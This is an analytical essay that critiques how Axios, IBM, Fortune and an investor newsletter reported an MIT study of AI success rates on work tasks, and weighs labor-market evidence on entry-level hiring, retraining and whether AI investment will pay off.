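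The rising tide also makes the historical comparison less reassuring. Older software could only follow rules written by programmers, so people kept the work that nobody could reduce to rules. AI can learn such work from examples. If it is improving at expert and routine text tasks together, clerks may have less left to specialize in. Autor and Thompson take seriously a future in which machines cause human expertise to lose its economic value, as well as a milder one in which people move from old kinds of work to new ones. Even in the milder future, they expect the new work to go mostly to people other than those who lost the old work.

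### What it costs to use AI

The survey gave models everything they needed, but a real company would have to arrange that itself. To reconcile a bank statement with the accounts, for example, an AI would need access to the bank records and the accounting system, and a way to find out who approved an unexplained payment. Economists call the expense of fitting a general technology to one company's work "last-mile" costs. Mertens and colleagues write in the July version that these costs could limit adoption, especially in smaller firms, and that regulation or the difficulty of supplying information may prevent some tasks from being automated at all.

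Thompson and Damian Saccocio, who lead MIT FutureTech, centered their argument on cost in Fortune in November 2026. They began with FutureTech's earlier study of computer vision (software that interprets images), which covered about 1,000 visual tasks in roughly 800 occupations. At the prices of the time, automation would have paid off for tasks that made up only 23% of the wages involved. A system costs about as much to build whether it replaces one hour of work or a hundred people's shifts, so a bread factory might pay for software that spots spoiled ingredients while a corner bakery would not. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy reports an estimate that, across the whole US economy, computer vision is worth using for less than 4% of what employers pay for labor.

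This argument is weaker for language models. As Thompson and Saccocio acknowledge, a company can rent a general-purpose model by the word instead of building its own system, so getting started costs far less. The bakery may well be able to afford a chatbot. For text work, the larger expense is often checking and correcting the answers, and getting from "usually right" to "reliably right" can cost the most.

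An example shows how these costs interact with a rising success rate. Suppose a task takes $100 of a worker's time, checking an AI answer takes $50, and the AI itself costs almost nothing. If the answer fails the check, the worker does the task from scratch.

| Success rate | Average cost with AI | Saving per task | Tasks needed to recover a $60,000 set-up cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $100 | $0 | never recovered |
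| 65% | $85 | $15 | 4,000 |
| 90% | $60 | $40 | 1,500 |

At a 50% success rate, AI would save no company money, whatever its size. At 65%, it saves money for companies with at least 4,000 such tasks, and at 90% for those with at least 1,500. So as success rates rise steadily, AI becomes worthwhile for the largest companies first, which fits Thompson's remark to Lorica that fixed costs favor large firms. Whether adoption is smooth depends on how many companies there are of each size. If a great many had around 2,000 such tasks, AI would not save most of them money at 65% but would at 90%, so adoption could surge even though the technology had improved gradually.

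Many answers that fail the study's standard need only minor edits, which the example ignores, so AI would often save more than the table suggests. But the example also ignores the errors that checkers miss, and a mistake that reaches a client can cost far more than the task did, as Axios's Deloitte example suggests.

### A delay, or a lasting limit?

The November essay supports Axios's view of how AI affects work now. Thompson and Saccocio write that for most tasks AI is "a collaborator rather than a replacement", which is reasonable when about a third of the best models' answers still need work. But their argument about cost mainly explains why replacement would be delayed. They expect firms to hand over work once AI is cheaper than a person, and write that this point "will arrive task by task and firm by firm". Success rates are rising, and nothing in the essay suggests that the cost of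 checking will rise to match. Some tasks may stay with people permanently because errors are too expensive or the law requires a human signature, but the essay doesn't estimate how many.

The essay's examples of what happens to workers are about pay. Satellite navigation reduced the expertise that driving a taxi required, and drivers' wages fell. Software took over routine checking from proofreaders, and the wages of those doing the remaining work rose. In Autor and Thompson's data, occupations that came to require more expertise tended to pay more and employ fewer people, so the proofreading example is not reassuring about employment.

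## IBM: steady change that businesses can see and manage

Axios wrote about workers in general, while IBM focused more on what the study means for companies. IBM's magazine *Think* ran *AI's advance is steady, not sudden, study finds* in April 2026. The article is a mostly accurate summary of the April version of the study. It said a steady climb could make changes "more visible to workers and businesses" and progress easier to track. It also reported the less reassuring findings that AI is improving quickly, that its long-term effects on jobs may be large, and that a gradual rise doesn't protect workers from automation.

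IBM described the change as visible and trackable but, unlike ZDNET and the study, didn't say that workers would have time to adapt. Seeing a change coming is of little use without time to respond, so IBM's reassurance depends on the study's argument that workers would have that time.

IBM also quoted the April version's sentence about "little evidence of crashing waves" but left out the part that contrasts this result with METR's. Its readers therefore wouldn't know that METR's tests on software tasks had found something much closer to a wave. The omission matters because IBM's own examples of a rising tide are about building software.

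### What IBM added to the study

Those examples came from Ayhan Sebin, who heads product incubation at IBM's Software Innovation Lab and took no part in the research. Sebin told *Think* that the crashing-wave story was always "less accurate in enterprise settings", where AI "quietly raises the floor across everything at once".

The study supports part of this, since newer models did better across most occupations and task lengths. But the researchers never observed AI at work inside a company. Sebin's claims about enterprises may well be true, but they are based on personal experience.

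Sebin also said that developers and non-technical experts are becoming "10x builders", who use AI to automate their own work and their organization's. The study didn't test this. Its participants graded finished answers, and nobody measured how much faster they worked with AI. METR's results also make software an awkward example of a rising tide. In the July version, Mertens and colleagues do find a shallow slope of -0.29 for computer and mathematical jobs, close to the overall -0.27, but the survey's self-contained text tasks leave out much of what building software involves.

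Finally, Sebin said that experts are becoming "agent managers", who direct several AI systems and check their output. The study didn't test this either, because each model wrote a single text answer and the survey collected no data on how people's roles were changing. But readers could easily mistake the idea for a finding. Digital Watch's *MIT study finds steady AI growth reshapes work* opens by stating that workplace roles are shifting toward overseeing AI.

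Sebin's description has some outside support. Fortune (2026) reported in June that companies making heavy use of AI were adding staff faster than the least exposed companies, and were looking for people who could direct AI and apply judgment. But entry-level jobs seemed to be a shrinking share of those companies' workforces. Sebin's account also implies that there would be few agent managers, since "only the best of the best" would be able to supervise several agents well. IBM's article doesn't discuss what the other experts would do, or how beginners would become good enough to manage agents.

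IBM sells AI to businesses, so it benefits if customers think of AI as something they can manage. Its products in May 2026 included Bob, a platform for software developers, and Concert, an AI system for coordinating a company's operations, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Two of its small Granite models were among the 41 models in the study. Sebin may still be right, but IBM's commercial interest is a good reason to look for evidence from elsewhere.

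Others at IBM have sounded less confident that the change is easy to follow. In *What AI means for the future of work*, Ruchir Puri, the company's chief scientist, told Brodsky that the technology had surprised everybody working on it. In *The Human Impact of AI* (June 2026), Nair, IBM's head of talent, cited a global study by the company's research institute as evidence that AI is advancing faster than employees, managers and organizations are prepared for.

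### Who can see the change coming

A company can measure AI's improvement directly by taking assignments from its own files, giving them to each new model, and having experienced staff grade the results. With around 560 graded answers from each model, the company would have about a four-in-five chance of detecting one year's gain at the April version's pace (from 60% to about 68%) at the usual level of statistical significance.

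A single worker has far fewer results to compare. Someone who gives AI 20 tasks this year and 20 similar ones next year should expect about 12 usable answers and then about 14, but luck alone could easily produce a difference of two. After three years at the same pace, about 16 of 20 answers would be usable (a success rate of about 82%), and that change is easier to notice. So a worker who keeps trying AI on the same kind of task would probably see the improvement, but later than a company that tests it systematically.

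Many workers aren't trying AI at all. *AI Is Changing Who Gets Hired Before It Changes How People Work* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) cites an August 2026 survey by the consultancy PwC in which 53% of US employees used AI at least a few times a year and 32% used it often. The other 47% may hear that AI is improving but have little experience of how well it does their own job.

Even managers who closely follow what AI can do may misjudge how it will affect their workforce. In a McKinsey survey about a year earlier, also cited by Rike and Buchanan, 32% of respondents expected AI to shrink their workforce within twelve months. In the 2026 survey, 14% said that it had, while two-thirds reported little or no change. The comparison is rough because the two surveys may not have covered the same companies, but it suggests that the forecasts were too pessimistic.

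People who haven't been hired yet are in the worst position to see the change. Suppose a department has 100 employees, of whom 12 leave each year, and it normally replaces them all. If AI allows it to manage with 94, it can hire 6 people instead of 12. The department has shrunk by 6% without laying anyone off, and its managers would reasonably call the change gradual, but applicants have lost half of the openings in a single year. Openings will stay at about that level for as long as the department keeps shrinking at the same pace.

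Visible progress could make trainee openings disappear sooner. A trainee often costs more than they contribute at first, and the employer expects to earn the money back later. If managers can see that AI will probably be able to do the trainee's future work in two years, they have a reason to stop hiring trainees now. The company would be responding sensibly to what it can foresee, but graduates would get no warning.

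The April version is also more specific than the coverage about which workers get time to adjust. Mertens and colleagues write that the long wait for near-perfect performance gives workers a window to adjust, "particularly in tasks with low tolerance for errors". Beginners often do work where errors are easier to tolerate. Someone senior checks a junior analyst's first draft anyway, so an AI draft that is right most of the time may be a good enough substitute. The senior staff who check the drafts are more likely to have the longest window.

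### Fewer beginners hired

Payroll records provide the most detailed test of this. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used data from the payroll company ADP on a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. These firms had 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees in any month. The study ranked occupations by how exposed their tasks are to language models and divided them into five groups.

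Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. The exposed jobs therefore had 19% fewer young workers than if their employment had kept pace with the rest (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). This gap was 15% in data to July 2025. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

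The gap came mainly from firms hiring fewer young people, and layoffs and resignations contributed little. Firms adjusted the number of people they employed rather than base pay. This resembles the department example, where people already working there see little change.

Specialists also took a long time to see the gap. Brynjolfsson and colleagues first documented it in August 2025, almost three years after ChatGPT came out, even though they had payroll records for millions of people. A 22-year-old applying for jobs could not have told whether AI, the economy or their own CV was to blame.

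Across all ages, employment at the firms in the sample rose by about 6% over the period, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no sign of economy-wide job losses from AI, in line with earlier research they cite, including 2025 work by Martha Gimbel and colleagues at the Yale Budget Lab. This overall stability supports IBM's view, but total employment is a poor measure of how beginners are doing, because they make up too small a part of the workforce to change it much.

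AI is a plausible cause of the 19% gap but not the only one. The gap remains when the researchers leave out technology firms and computer occupations, or account for remote work and each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates. It kept widening long after interest rates peaked. The declines are concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them, and employment is flat or rising where they mostly use it for help with their own work. Higher interest rates alone would not predict that difference.

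However, the gap shrinks when the researchers account for the education each occupation requires, and some of the divergence began before ChatGPT. The gap is also smaller in national surveys than in the ADP data, which overrepresent large firms and exposed occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their results as early indicators, not estimates of AI's effect. AI has probably contributed to the gap, but the 19% figure doesn't measure the share of young people's jobs that AI has eliminated.

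A second piece of evidence concerns office work as a whole. In November 2026, the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labor market, and RAISE US, a nonprofit that wants to help workers adapt to AI, published a report called *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*. It compared actual white-collar employment with what it would have been if the growth from 2005 to 2019 had continued. Irwin and Brown (2026) reported in *1m+ missing jobs* that the US has about 31.9 million of these jobs, 1.5 million (about 4.5%) fewer than the 33.4 million the old trend would have produced. According to *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, the missing workers are "not being hired in the first place".

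White-collar employment has also fallen in absolute terms, by about 700,000 jobs since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million. An overly optimistic old trend therefore does not fully explain the problem.

But this method can't separate AI from anything else that changed after 2019. Companies hired office workers very quickly during the pandemic and then cut back, and borrowing became more expensive. The report names both as possible contributors. The 1.5 million figure also depends on the assumption that white-collar jobs would otherwise have kept growing as they did before the pandemic.

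The report's figures on job advertisements relate somewhat more directly to AI. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of postings in the year to June 2026 was a modest 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average, while the share across the whole economy hardly changed. A general slump in hiring is therefore a less likely explanation, although industries that use a lot of AI differ from others in many ways.

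In September the Census Bureau published a third study, *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), in which Orr, Tucker and Warren follow graduates and measure how exposed each college major is to AI. They looked at which jobs recent graduates in each major had taken before generative AI spread, and how much of the work in those jobs AI could affect. Using these earlier jobs keeps graduates' later reactions to AI from distorting the measure.

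For new graduates in the most exposed majors, initial employment fell by five percentage points and earnings by 13%, partly because more of them went into lower-paying sectors. That shift helps explain why the unemployment rate has been such a poor warning sign, since a graduate who wanted an office career but took a job in a shop counts as employed. The study has yet to rule out other shocks to the same majors, such as a slump in technology hiring.

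The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* is more skeptical and concludes that exposure to AI does not appear to be driving the weak market for young graduates. The share of recent graduates in jobs that don't require a degree has risen slightly over the last three years, but it was higher in 2017, well before ChatGPT. This is a useful caution against claims of a crisis, but an average for all graduates could still hide a worse outcome for those in the most exposed majors, whom Orr and colleagues studied.

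Counts of layoffs that employers attribute to AI are less useful for this question. They may overstate AI's effect on employment because of the "AI-washing" that Axios mentioned, and they may also understate it because companies don't announce the hires they decided not to make. If AI affects employment mostly through hiring, a low count of AI layoffs should reassure experienced workers more than graduates.

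The latest monthly figures are better for office workers. The US added 165,000 jobs in October 2026, about 70,000 of them in professional and business services, according to Marketplace's *Latest jobs report shows a white-collar hiring turnaround* (2026). Irwin (2026) reported in *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* that finance and professional services also led that month's job openings, and the overall rate of openings was the highest since May 2024.

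This counts against the idea that AI is already steadily reducing white-collar employment. But it is only one month of data, and the overall hiring rate didn't rise along with openings. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research suggesting that generative AI can lead employers to post more jobs they are less intent on filling. Neither report separates beginners from experienced workers.

### Using the time to retrain

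The case for optimism in the "rising tide" study assumes that people will use the extra years to adapt. There is much more evidence from 2026 that workers need new skills than that they are acquiring them.

Employers may be overestimating how ready their staff are for AI. IBM's *Only 25% of workers are using AI*, based on a 2026 survey of more than 2,000 chief executives, found that 86% of them thought their staff were ready, but only 25% of workers used AI regularly in their jobs. A company that believes its staff are ready has little reason to pay for training, although using AI is not the same as being trained for different work.

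In a 2026 survey by the National Association of Colleges and Employers, more than a third of entry-level jobs required AI skills, nearly three times the share in fall 2025. Greathouse (2026), in *AI is breaking the career ladder. We need a career lattice*, cites this survey but argues that familiarity with AI is not enough. Greathouse says junior work also taught people judgment, so employers who automate it without replacing that training may run short of managers later. This is an opinion piece, but it identifies a weakness in Sebin's picture of 2035, because the people managing agents then will need somewhere to learn the job.

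Students can't respond quickly even when they see the change. A person who started a four-year degree in the fall of 2022 chose it before ChatGPT existed and graduated in 2026, into the market that Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe. According to a Goldman Sachs analysis that Fortune (2026) reported on in June, such adjustments have usually taken a few years because students first have to see how older classmates fare, and by then it is hard to change majors. Goldman thought the current shift might be faster because AI is so much in the news. But the Economic Innovation Group, a research organization, found no sign of students avoiding the degrees most exposed to AI.

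For people already working, the size of the task depends on which jobs they would move to. In *Workforce in motion*, a McKinsey report from September, Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) estimate that about 11 million US workers in declining occupations may need to change jobs over the next decade. Their estimate ranges from six to 16 million, depending on how fast employers adopt automation and how that affects demand for labor. They expect the economy to create more jobs than automation replaces.

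Workers in declining occupations will find it hard to move into growing ones. Only about one in seven could do so with little or no retraining, and almost half have no established route. Roughly 85% of the growing jobs require a credential or certificate. More than 70% of the declining employment is in the lower-paid two-fifths of the job market, so many of the people who most need to retrain are among those least able to afford time off work to do it.

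Much of the expected growth is in healthcare, construction and management. The first two involve a lot of physical work, so moving into them would take people away from the text tasks where Mertens and colleagues found AI improving almost everywhere. That makes them safer than another desk job, but an office clerk can't become a nurse or an electrician after a short course. Several years is enough time for one such change if the person starts early, knows what to train for and can pay for it.

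RAISE US started in June 2026 with more than $500 million for education and training, Boak (2026) reported in *AI is plowing through the workplace*. Its first partners are Arkansas, Connecticut, Maryland and Utah, and IBM is among the employers involved. Divided among the 11 million workers in McKinsey's estimate, $500 million would come to about $45 each. The group intends to test programs and incentives with states and employers rather than pay for everyone's retraining, which others would have to fund.

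## Fortune: AI work is mostly "minimally sufficient"

Axios and IBM wrote mainly about how fast AI is changing work, while Tristan Bove focused more on the quality of AI's work in Fortune's *MIT created duplicate AI workers to tackle thousands of different tasks* (3 April 2026). The headline also includes the assessment "Most of the time AI is still just 'minimally sufficient'". The "duplicate AI workers" were the study's 41 language models, which only wrote a single answer to each task they received.

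Bove compared AI with "a disenchanted intern" who meets the minimum standard but struggles to do good work without help. According to Fortune, AI models scored a 7 in roughly 65% of tasks as of late 2025, and their chance of producing "superior" work never exceeded 50%. Bove concluded that AI is "more likely to fail than succeed" when a job requires multiple steps, creativity or precision. The newsletter Trend Compass later repeated these claims.

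Bove was right that people often need to fix AI's work. But the grades in both versions of the study show that the headline misdescribes the work that was good enough to use.

### How the grades split

"Minimally sufficient" (7) is the lowest passing grade, and the study's success rate also counts answers that workers rated as average (8) or superior (9). In the July version, Mertens and colleagues report that 60.0% of answers scored 7 or higher, 49.7% scored 8 or higher and 27.0% scored 9, so 10.3% scored exactly 7 and 22.7% exactly 8.

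Bove had only the April version, but it suggests the same split. It has a separate curve of success against task duration for each of the three standards. The table shows what those curves imply for a task of two and a half hours, the median length in the April data.

| Quality of the answer | Score | July version, all answers | April curves, 2.5-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs edits or redoing | 1–6 | 40.0% | 40% |
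| Only minimally sufficient | 7 | 10.3% | 11% |
| Average for a human worker | 8 | 22.7% | 23% |
| Superior | 9 | 27.0% | 26% |

Only about one answer in ten was "just" minimally sufficient. On the April curves, the share of answers scoring exactly 7 is 10% to 11% whether the task takes five minutes or forty hours. Of the July answers that were usable without edits, 17% were minimally sufficient, 38% were average and 45% were superior, the top grade.

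The 65% figure has the same problem, because it counts every answer that scored at least 7. The April curves suggest that, across all models released in 2025, about 10% of answers to a two-and-a-half-hour task scored exactly 7.

The mistake is easy to make, and the study's publicity made it easier. MIT FutureTech's announcement of the April version said that models had completed 60% of tasks at a level a manager would call "minimally sufficient", and that "only 26%" of the results were superior. The grade for average work appeared only in a chart and its notes. A reader could easily assume that the other 34% were barely good enough, when about two-thirds of them were as good as an average worker's. MIT FutureTech's website reposted the headline and opening of Fortune's article without comment.

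One statistic, the median score of 7, does favor the headline. But the median would have been 8 if another 0.3% of the July answers had scored an 8.

In the April curves, models released before 2025 succeeded at a two-and-a-half-hour task about 55% of the time, and models released in 2025 about 63%. Nearly all of that gain came from superior answers, which rose from 21% to 28%, while the share scoring exactly 7 fell slightly. The exact numbers are uncertain, but there is no sign that AI had stopped improving once it met the minimum standard.

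### Uneven work

The AI answers were much more uneven than the work of an intern who always did the minimum. More than a quarter were rated better than an average worker's, and 40% were not usable as they stood.

One of the bad answers in the July version does resemble the work of Bove's intern. The task was to plan a live training session for 25 employees, one of them visually impaired, who were switching to a new login system. The answer mostly turned the instructions into headings. The "Post-Training Quiz" section contained only the words "Take Post-Training Quiz". The answer's ideas for accessibility included sign language interpretation, which wouldn't help the visually impaired employee. A good answer to the same task proposed checking that employee's screen reader before the session and describing aloud everything that happened on screen.

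Uneven work is harder for an employer to use than reliably mediocre work. If every answer met the minimum standard, a company could give AI the tasks where that is enough and check the results only occasionally.

Some of the unevenness comes from mixing strong and weak models, and some probably comes from the graders, since only one worker graded each answer and some people grade more generously than others. But newer models are uneven even on their own. On the April curves, models released in 2025 failed a two-and-a-half-hour task about 37% of the time and earned the top grade 28% of the time.

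Most of the answers that failed were still of some use. Scores of 1 to 3 mean "not useful", while scores of 4 to 6 mean useful after major, moderate or minor edits. In the July version, the 10th percentile score was 4, so at most about one answer in ten was "not useful". Roughly 30% of all answers therefore gave a worker something to start from but needed editing, which fits Bove's phrase about needing "a human hand".

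### The time on the chart is human time

Bove wrote in Fortune that AI's chance of earning a 9 stayed below 50% "regardless of how much time an AI model had to complete a task". This misreads the study's main chart, whose horizontal axis is labeled "Human Time to Complete Task". The researchers didn't give the models different amounts of time, and a model probably answered even a task that would take a human forty hours within minutes.

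Bove reads the study as showing that AI has hit a limit that more time can't overcome. On that reading, the downward slope would even mean that AI does worse the longer it works. The study tested neither idea, and its data can't show whether the models would have written better answers with more computing time or a chance to revise.

The study actually found that the models did not earn a 9 more than half the time at any task length. On the April curve, they earned a 9 on about 33% of attempts at five-minute tasks and 21% at forty-hour tasks. These figures cover all 41 models, including some small and old ones. In the July version, the fitted trend for the leading models does reach 50% for superior work sometime after its starting quarter.

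Bove also wrote that it "remains unknown" whether AI will ever reach excellent performance. Although nobody can be sure, the researchers estimated in the April version that superior work would reach success rates of 80–95% several years later than minimally sufficient work. Their July projection for superior work is more optimistic. Bove correctly reported the recent pace of improvement as up to 11 percentage points a year.

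### What a score of 9 shows

The claim that AI is "more likely to fail than succeed" on demanding work counts every score below 9 as a failure. But a 9 means better than the average worker would produce. A worker who was always exactly average would never earn a 9, yet most employers would still say they were doing the job. In the July version, 22.7% of the AI answers were at this average level.

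Whether 27% is a low share of superior answers depends on how often people earn a 9. AI would be nearly level with experienced workers if they did so on 30% of these tasks, but far behind if they did so on 60%. The survey didn't measure this, because the graders saw five AI answers to each task and no human ones. Mertens and colleagues mention GDPval, an OpenAI evaluation that compares AI's work with that of human professionals, but it covers far fewer occupations.

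The high grades also need cautious reading because there were no human answers for comparison. Graders had to compare each answer with what they remembered or imagined of an average colleague's work. The best of five answers may also have looked superior because the other four were worse. The 27% is therefore the share of answers that impressed an experienced worker, and it doesn't show that AI would beat an average employee on 27% of tasks.

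Bove's argument has another gap, because a strictly graded task is not necessarily a difficult one. The researchers didn't sort tasks by the number of steps, creativity or precision they required. AI's success rates in the April version were below average but still above half in the job families closest to creative and precise work, which were arts and design (55%) and architecture and engineering (53%).

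Task length is a rough guide to the number of steps. For a forty-hour task, the April curves give a 51% chance of an answer that is at least minimally sufficient, a 40% chance of at least average quality and a 21% chance of superior quality. For models released in 2025, the chance of at least average quality drops below 50% once tasks take longer than about six and a half hours. The data do support a version of Bove's claim, which is that these models usually fell short of an average worker on tasks that take a person most of a working day or longer.

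Some tasks with many steps went well. In one of the July examples, a hotel manager needs a weekend schedule that uses no more than 760 hours of labor. Two housekeepers are absent on Saturday, a trainee has to work alongside someone experienced, and everyone must have 12 hours' rest between shifts. The good answer lists every shift by name and gives a total of 514 hours. The bad answer states that it meets the rules but doesn't total the hours. Its shifts come to about 400 hours, which is within the limit, but the manager would have to add them up to find out.

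### Errors that a passing grade can miss

Bove's practical conclusion, that AI still needs human help, is sound for the models in the study. In both versions, about four in ten answers were not usable without changes. An employer who wanted work of at least average quality, with no editing, would have got it about half the time.

The article's examples point to another problem, fabrication, which the grades may understate. According to Fortune, two reports Deloitte produced in 2025 for government clients in Australia and Canada were full of fabricated material. Bove also mentions a law firm that apologized after AI-generated fake citations appeared in a bankruptcy filing.

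An invented source can look exactly like a real one, so a worker who finds an answer clear, complete and professional might give it a 9 without noticing that it cites a report that doesn't exist. Good writing can make such errors more dangerous, because people tend to check polished work less carefully. A passing grade shows that an answer looked good enough to someone who knows the job. That is useful evidence for a meeting agenda or a first draft, but for a government report or a court filing, someone also has to check the facts.

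These cases show why the success rate alone is a poor guide to what is safe to automate. The study counts a clumsy paragraph and a made-up court case as the same kind of failure if the grader notices both, although the paragraph takes a few minutes to fix and the made-up case can lose a firm its client. The cases don't show how often AI fabricates things, because reports without fabrications don't make the news.

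Higher success rates will reduce this risk but not remove it. At a 95% success rate, the top of the April projection for 2029, a consulting firm that sent out 200 AI-written reports a year without checking them would still send out about ten inadequate ones, and it wouldn't know which. Bove quoted the researchers' caution that widespread automation "may still be some distance away", particularly where there is little tolerance for errors.

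## Trend Compass: the study shows AI falling short of the hype

Fortune's low opinion of AI's work reached investors through Trend Compass (in full, I-System TrendCompass), Alex Krainer's newsletter of market reports and trading signals for paying subscribers. On 30 April 2026, four weeks after Bove's article, Krainer devoted an issue, *AI: "minimally sufficient" (for the most part)*, to the "rising tide" study.

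Krainer calls the study "further corroboration" of doubts about AI that the newsletter had raised earlier that month. Krainer says the results "weren't great" and cites the ones Fortune had stressed, including the 65% figure, the 50% ceiling on superior work, and AI's weaker performance in skilled fields such as law and IT. Krainer concludes that AI is "good enough to pass but not good enough to impress" and still needs a lot of human oversight.

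Krainer only then concedes that AI is improving and reports the projection of 80–95% by 2029. Krainer also repeats the study's account of a gradual rise that won't replace jobs overnight, and hopes that "over the long run" the massive investment in AI will produce something better than minimally sufficient work. Krainer's final judgment is "kinda OK but not really".

The concession takes up one paragraph, but it is probably the most important part of the study for investors. Share prices depend more on companies' future earnings than on what AI could do in the summer of 2025. The survey also contained a good deal of the better work Krainer was hoping for, since about a quarter of the answers earned the top grade.

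### What the study could corroborate

Krainer's two earlier articles were *Delusional spiraling: is AI going psychotic?* (2 April) and *New battlefront: AI vs. truth* (9 April). *The AI money pit* (Krainer, 2026), the 25 May issue, lists the complaints from all three April articles: AI has trouble with truth and reality, reflects its creators' political bias, tends to make things up, and is good at solving only certain, limited types of problem.

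The study has little bearing on most of this. Delusional spirals, for instance, develop over long conversations. Stanford HAI's *AI's Delusional Spirals and What to Do About Them* explains that chatbots tend to be overly enthusiastic, so they may put a user's delusions in a positive light and dismiss evidence against them. The FutureTech researchers collected a single answer to each work task, so they couldn't have observed a spiral. They didn't measure political bias either, and their grades don't separate invented facts from other faults.

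Contrary to Trend Compass's reading, the study found that AI could handle a wide range of problems, at least within text work. In the April version, Mertens and colleagues report that more than half of AI's answers were usable without edits in 21 of 22 job families. The exception was legal work, at 47%.

Krainer also contrasts "routine" tasks in construction and maintenance with skilled work in law and IT. Krainer is right about which fields did better. In the April version, AI's success rate was 71% in construction and 56% in computer and mathematical jobs. But the researchers didn't sort tasks into routine and skilled, and the contrast doesn't hold elsewhere in their data. Healthcare practitioners are highly skilled, yet AI succeeded on 66% of their text tasks, above the overall rate of 60%. The healthcare figure is based on almost 1,400 answers, compared with 210 for construction.

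### Signs that Krainer relied on Fortune

Several of Krainer's phrases and mistakes also appear in Bove's article for Fortune.

| | Mertens and colleagues, April version | Fortune | Krainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison for AI | none with an intern | "disenchanted intern" | "disenchanted intern" |
| The 65% figure | share of answers scoring 7 or higher on tasks of 3 to 4 hours | a 7 in roughly 65% of tasks | "minimally sufficient" on about 65% of tasks |
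| Superior work | below 50% at every length of human task | below 50% however much time the AI had | below 50%, "even with more time or compute" |
| Yearly gain | 8 to 11 percentage points | up to 11 percentage points | "allegedly up to 11%" |
| Projection for 2029 | most tasks reach 80–95% success | most models can do 80–95% of tasks | most models could do 80–95% of tasks |

The last row is the most telling because both articles attach the word "most" to the models instead of the tasks. Two people could pick out the same numbers independently, but they are less likely to make the same small mistake and also think of a disenchanted intern. Krainer doesn't cite Fortune, but probably drew on Bove's article or a summary of it. Krainer must also have had another source, because the terms "rising tide" and "crashing waves" don't appear in Bove's article.

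Krainer repeats Bove's confusion of human time with AI time. By adding "compute" (computing power), Krainer also makes the stronger claim that AI can't do superior work even if a company spends more on running it. That would matter to investors, because much of the money going into AI pays for computing power. But the researchers didn't vary the time or the computing power available for an answer.

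The closest the researchers came to comparing models by computing power was comparing large models with small ones, since larger models generally need more of it. On the April curves, large models have a 29% chance of earning the top grade on a two-and-a-half-hour task, and small models have a 22% chance. Both are below 50%, as Krainer wrote, but the larger models did better.

The change from 11 percentage points to 11% is a smaller slip. Starting from 65%, a gain of 11 percentage points reaches 76% after a year, while growth of 11% reaches about 72%, so Krainer's wording makes progress sound somewhat slower than the figure in Fortune does.

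### Measuring the study against the forecasts

Krainer writes that AI "might not live up to the hype" but doesn't name anyone's forecast. Whether the study supports this depends on which expectations count as hype.

Dario Amodei predicted that AI could surpass almost all humans at almost everything shortly after 2027, a forecast MIT FutureTech quoted in its announcement. The study projects slower progress. In the April version, the leading models of the third quarter of 2025 succeeded on about 68% of three-hour tasks. At the pace of improvement given in that version, leading models would reach about 84% in early 2028, so roughly one answer in six would still need editing.

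That is hard to reconcile with AI surpassing almost everyone, unless experienced workers' first attempts also need editing about that often. The survey has no human answers for comparison, so this possibility can't be ruled out. Its scale also stops well short of Amodei's standard, since an AI that always earned a 9 might still be worse than a large minority of workers.

AI 2027, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, is more extreme. In it, AI becomes better than the best human programmers in early 2027, speeds up AI research, and far exceeds human abilities by the end of that year. The study's projection is much slower than this too, but it is weak evidence against the scenario because the researchers assumed that AI would keep improving at a constant pace, while the scenario depends on the pace increasing once AI does the research.

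The survey also measured the wrong kind of work for testing AI 2027. The scenario could begin with AI that is excellent at programming and research but only fair at scheduling hotel staff. METR's tests on software tasks are more relevant, and in those tests the best models can now finish work that takes a person about a week. As of December 2026, the deadlines in both forecasts are still ahead.

### Whether AI will pay

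Krainer's main concern seems to be money. In *The AI money pit*, Krainer describes an industry that responds to AI's flaws by buying more chips and servers, and asks where the trillions of dollars will come from. Larry Fink, head of the investment company BlackRock, suggested in March that much of the money would come from savings, pensions and insurance. Krainer wonders whether the result will be worth having if it amounts to better search engines or "mediocre virtual employees".

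The study contains nothing about revenue, costs or share prices, so it can't be used to settle that question. A mediocre product can be well worth buying. Suppose an AI subscription costs $20 a month and a worker's time costs $40 an hour. The subscription pays for itself if it saves the worker half an hour a month, and an AI that fails on a third of tasks could easily do that.

A success rate of 65%, or even 95%, doesn't show whether AI will be profitable for investors, who could lose money even if customers get a bargain. If companies spent $1 trillion on data centers that lasted five years, they would need $200 billion a year just to recover the cost. At $20 a month, that is the entire revenue from about 830 million subscriptions, with nothing left for electricity or staff.

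Evidence from the companies is more relevant. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), corporate investment in AI more than doubled worldwide in 2025, and revenue at the leading AI companies grew at historically fast rates. That revenue growth counts against the idea that customers find the work useless, but it doesn't show that revenue will catch up with spending. The report also estimates that by early 2026 US consumers were getting $172 billion a year in value from generative AI beyond what they paid for it, which doesn't go to investors.

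Investors' expectations in early 2026 were also more mixed than the word "hype" suggests. In February Tom Essaye, president of the market newsletter Sevens Report, described two nearly opposite fears. One was that the biggest technology companies were weakening their finances with a "massive bet" on wide adoption. The other was that AI would work so well that it would eliminate entire companies. Ed Yardeni of Yardeni Research, quoted by London South East, thought the stock market had been treating AI as "our Frankenstein monster". In *Markets in Focus* (2026), dated 1 April, MSCI described a sell-off across the software industry and expected markets to remain sensitive to stories about AI.

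So even if Krainer were right that AI is worse than people think, it wouldn't be bad news for every share. A company that builds data centers might lose customers, while a software company that investors had expected AI to ruin might recover. In May, Krainer himself suggested to investors that building data centers would raise demand for copper and other metals, perhaps by an average of 400,000 tons of copper a year over the next decade. He didn't suggest betting against AI. Demand for metals could rise whether or not the AI in those data centers ever does superior work, provided the building continues.

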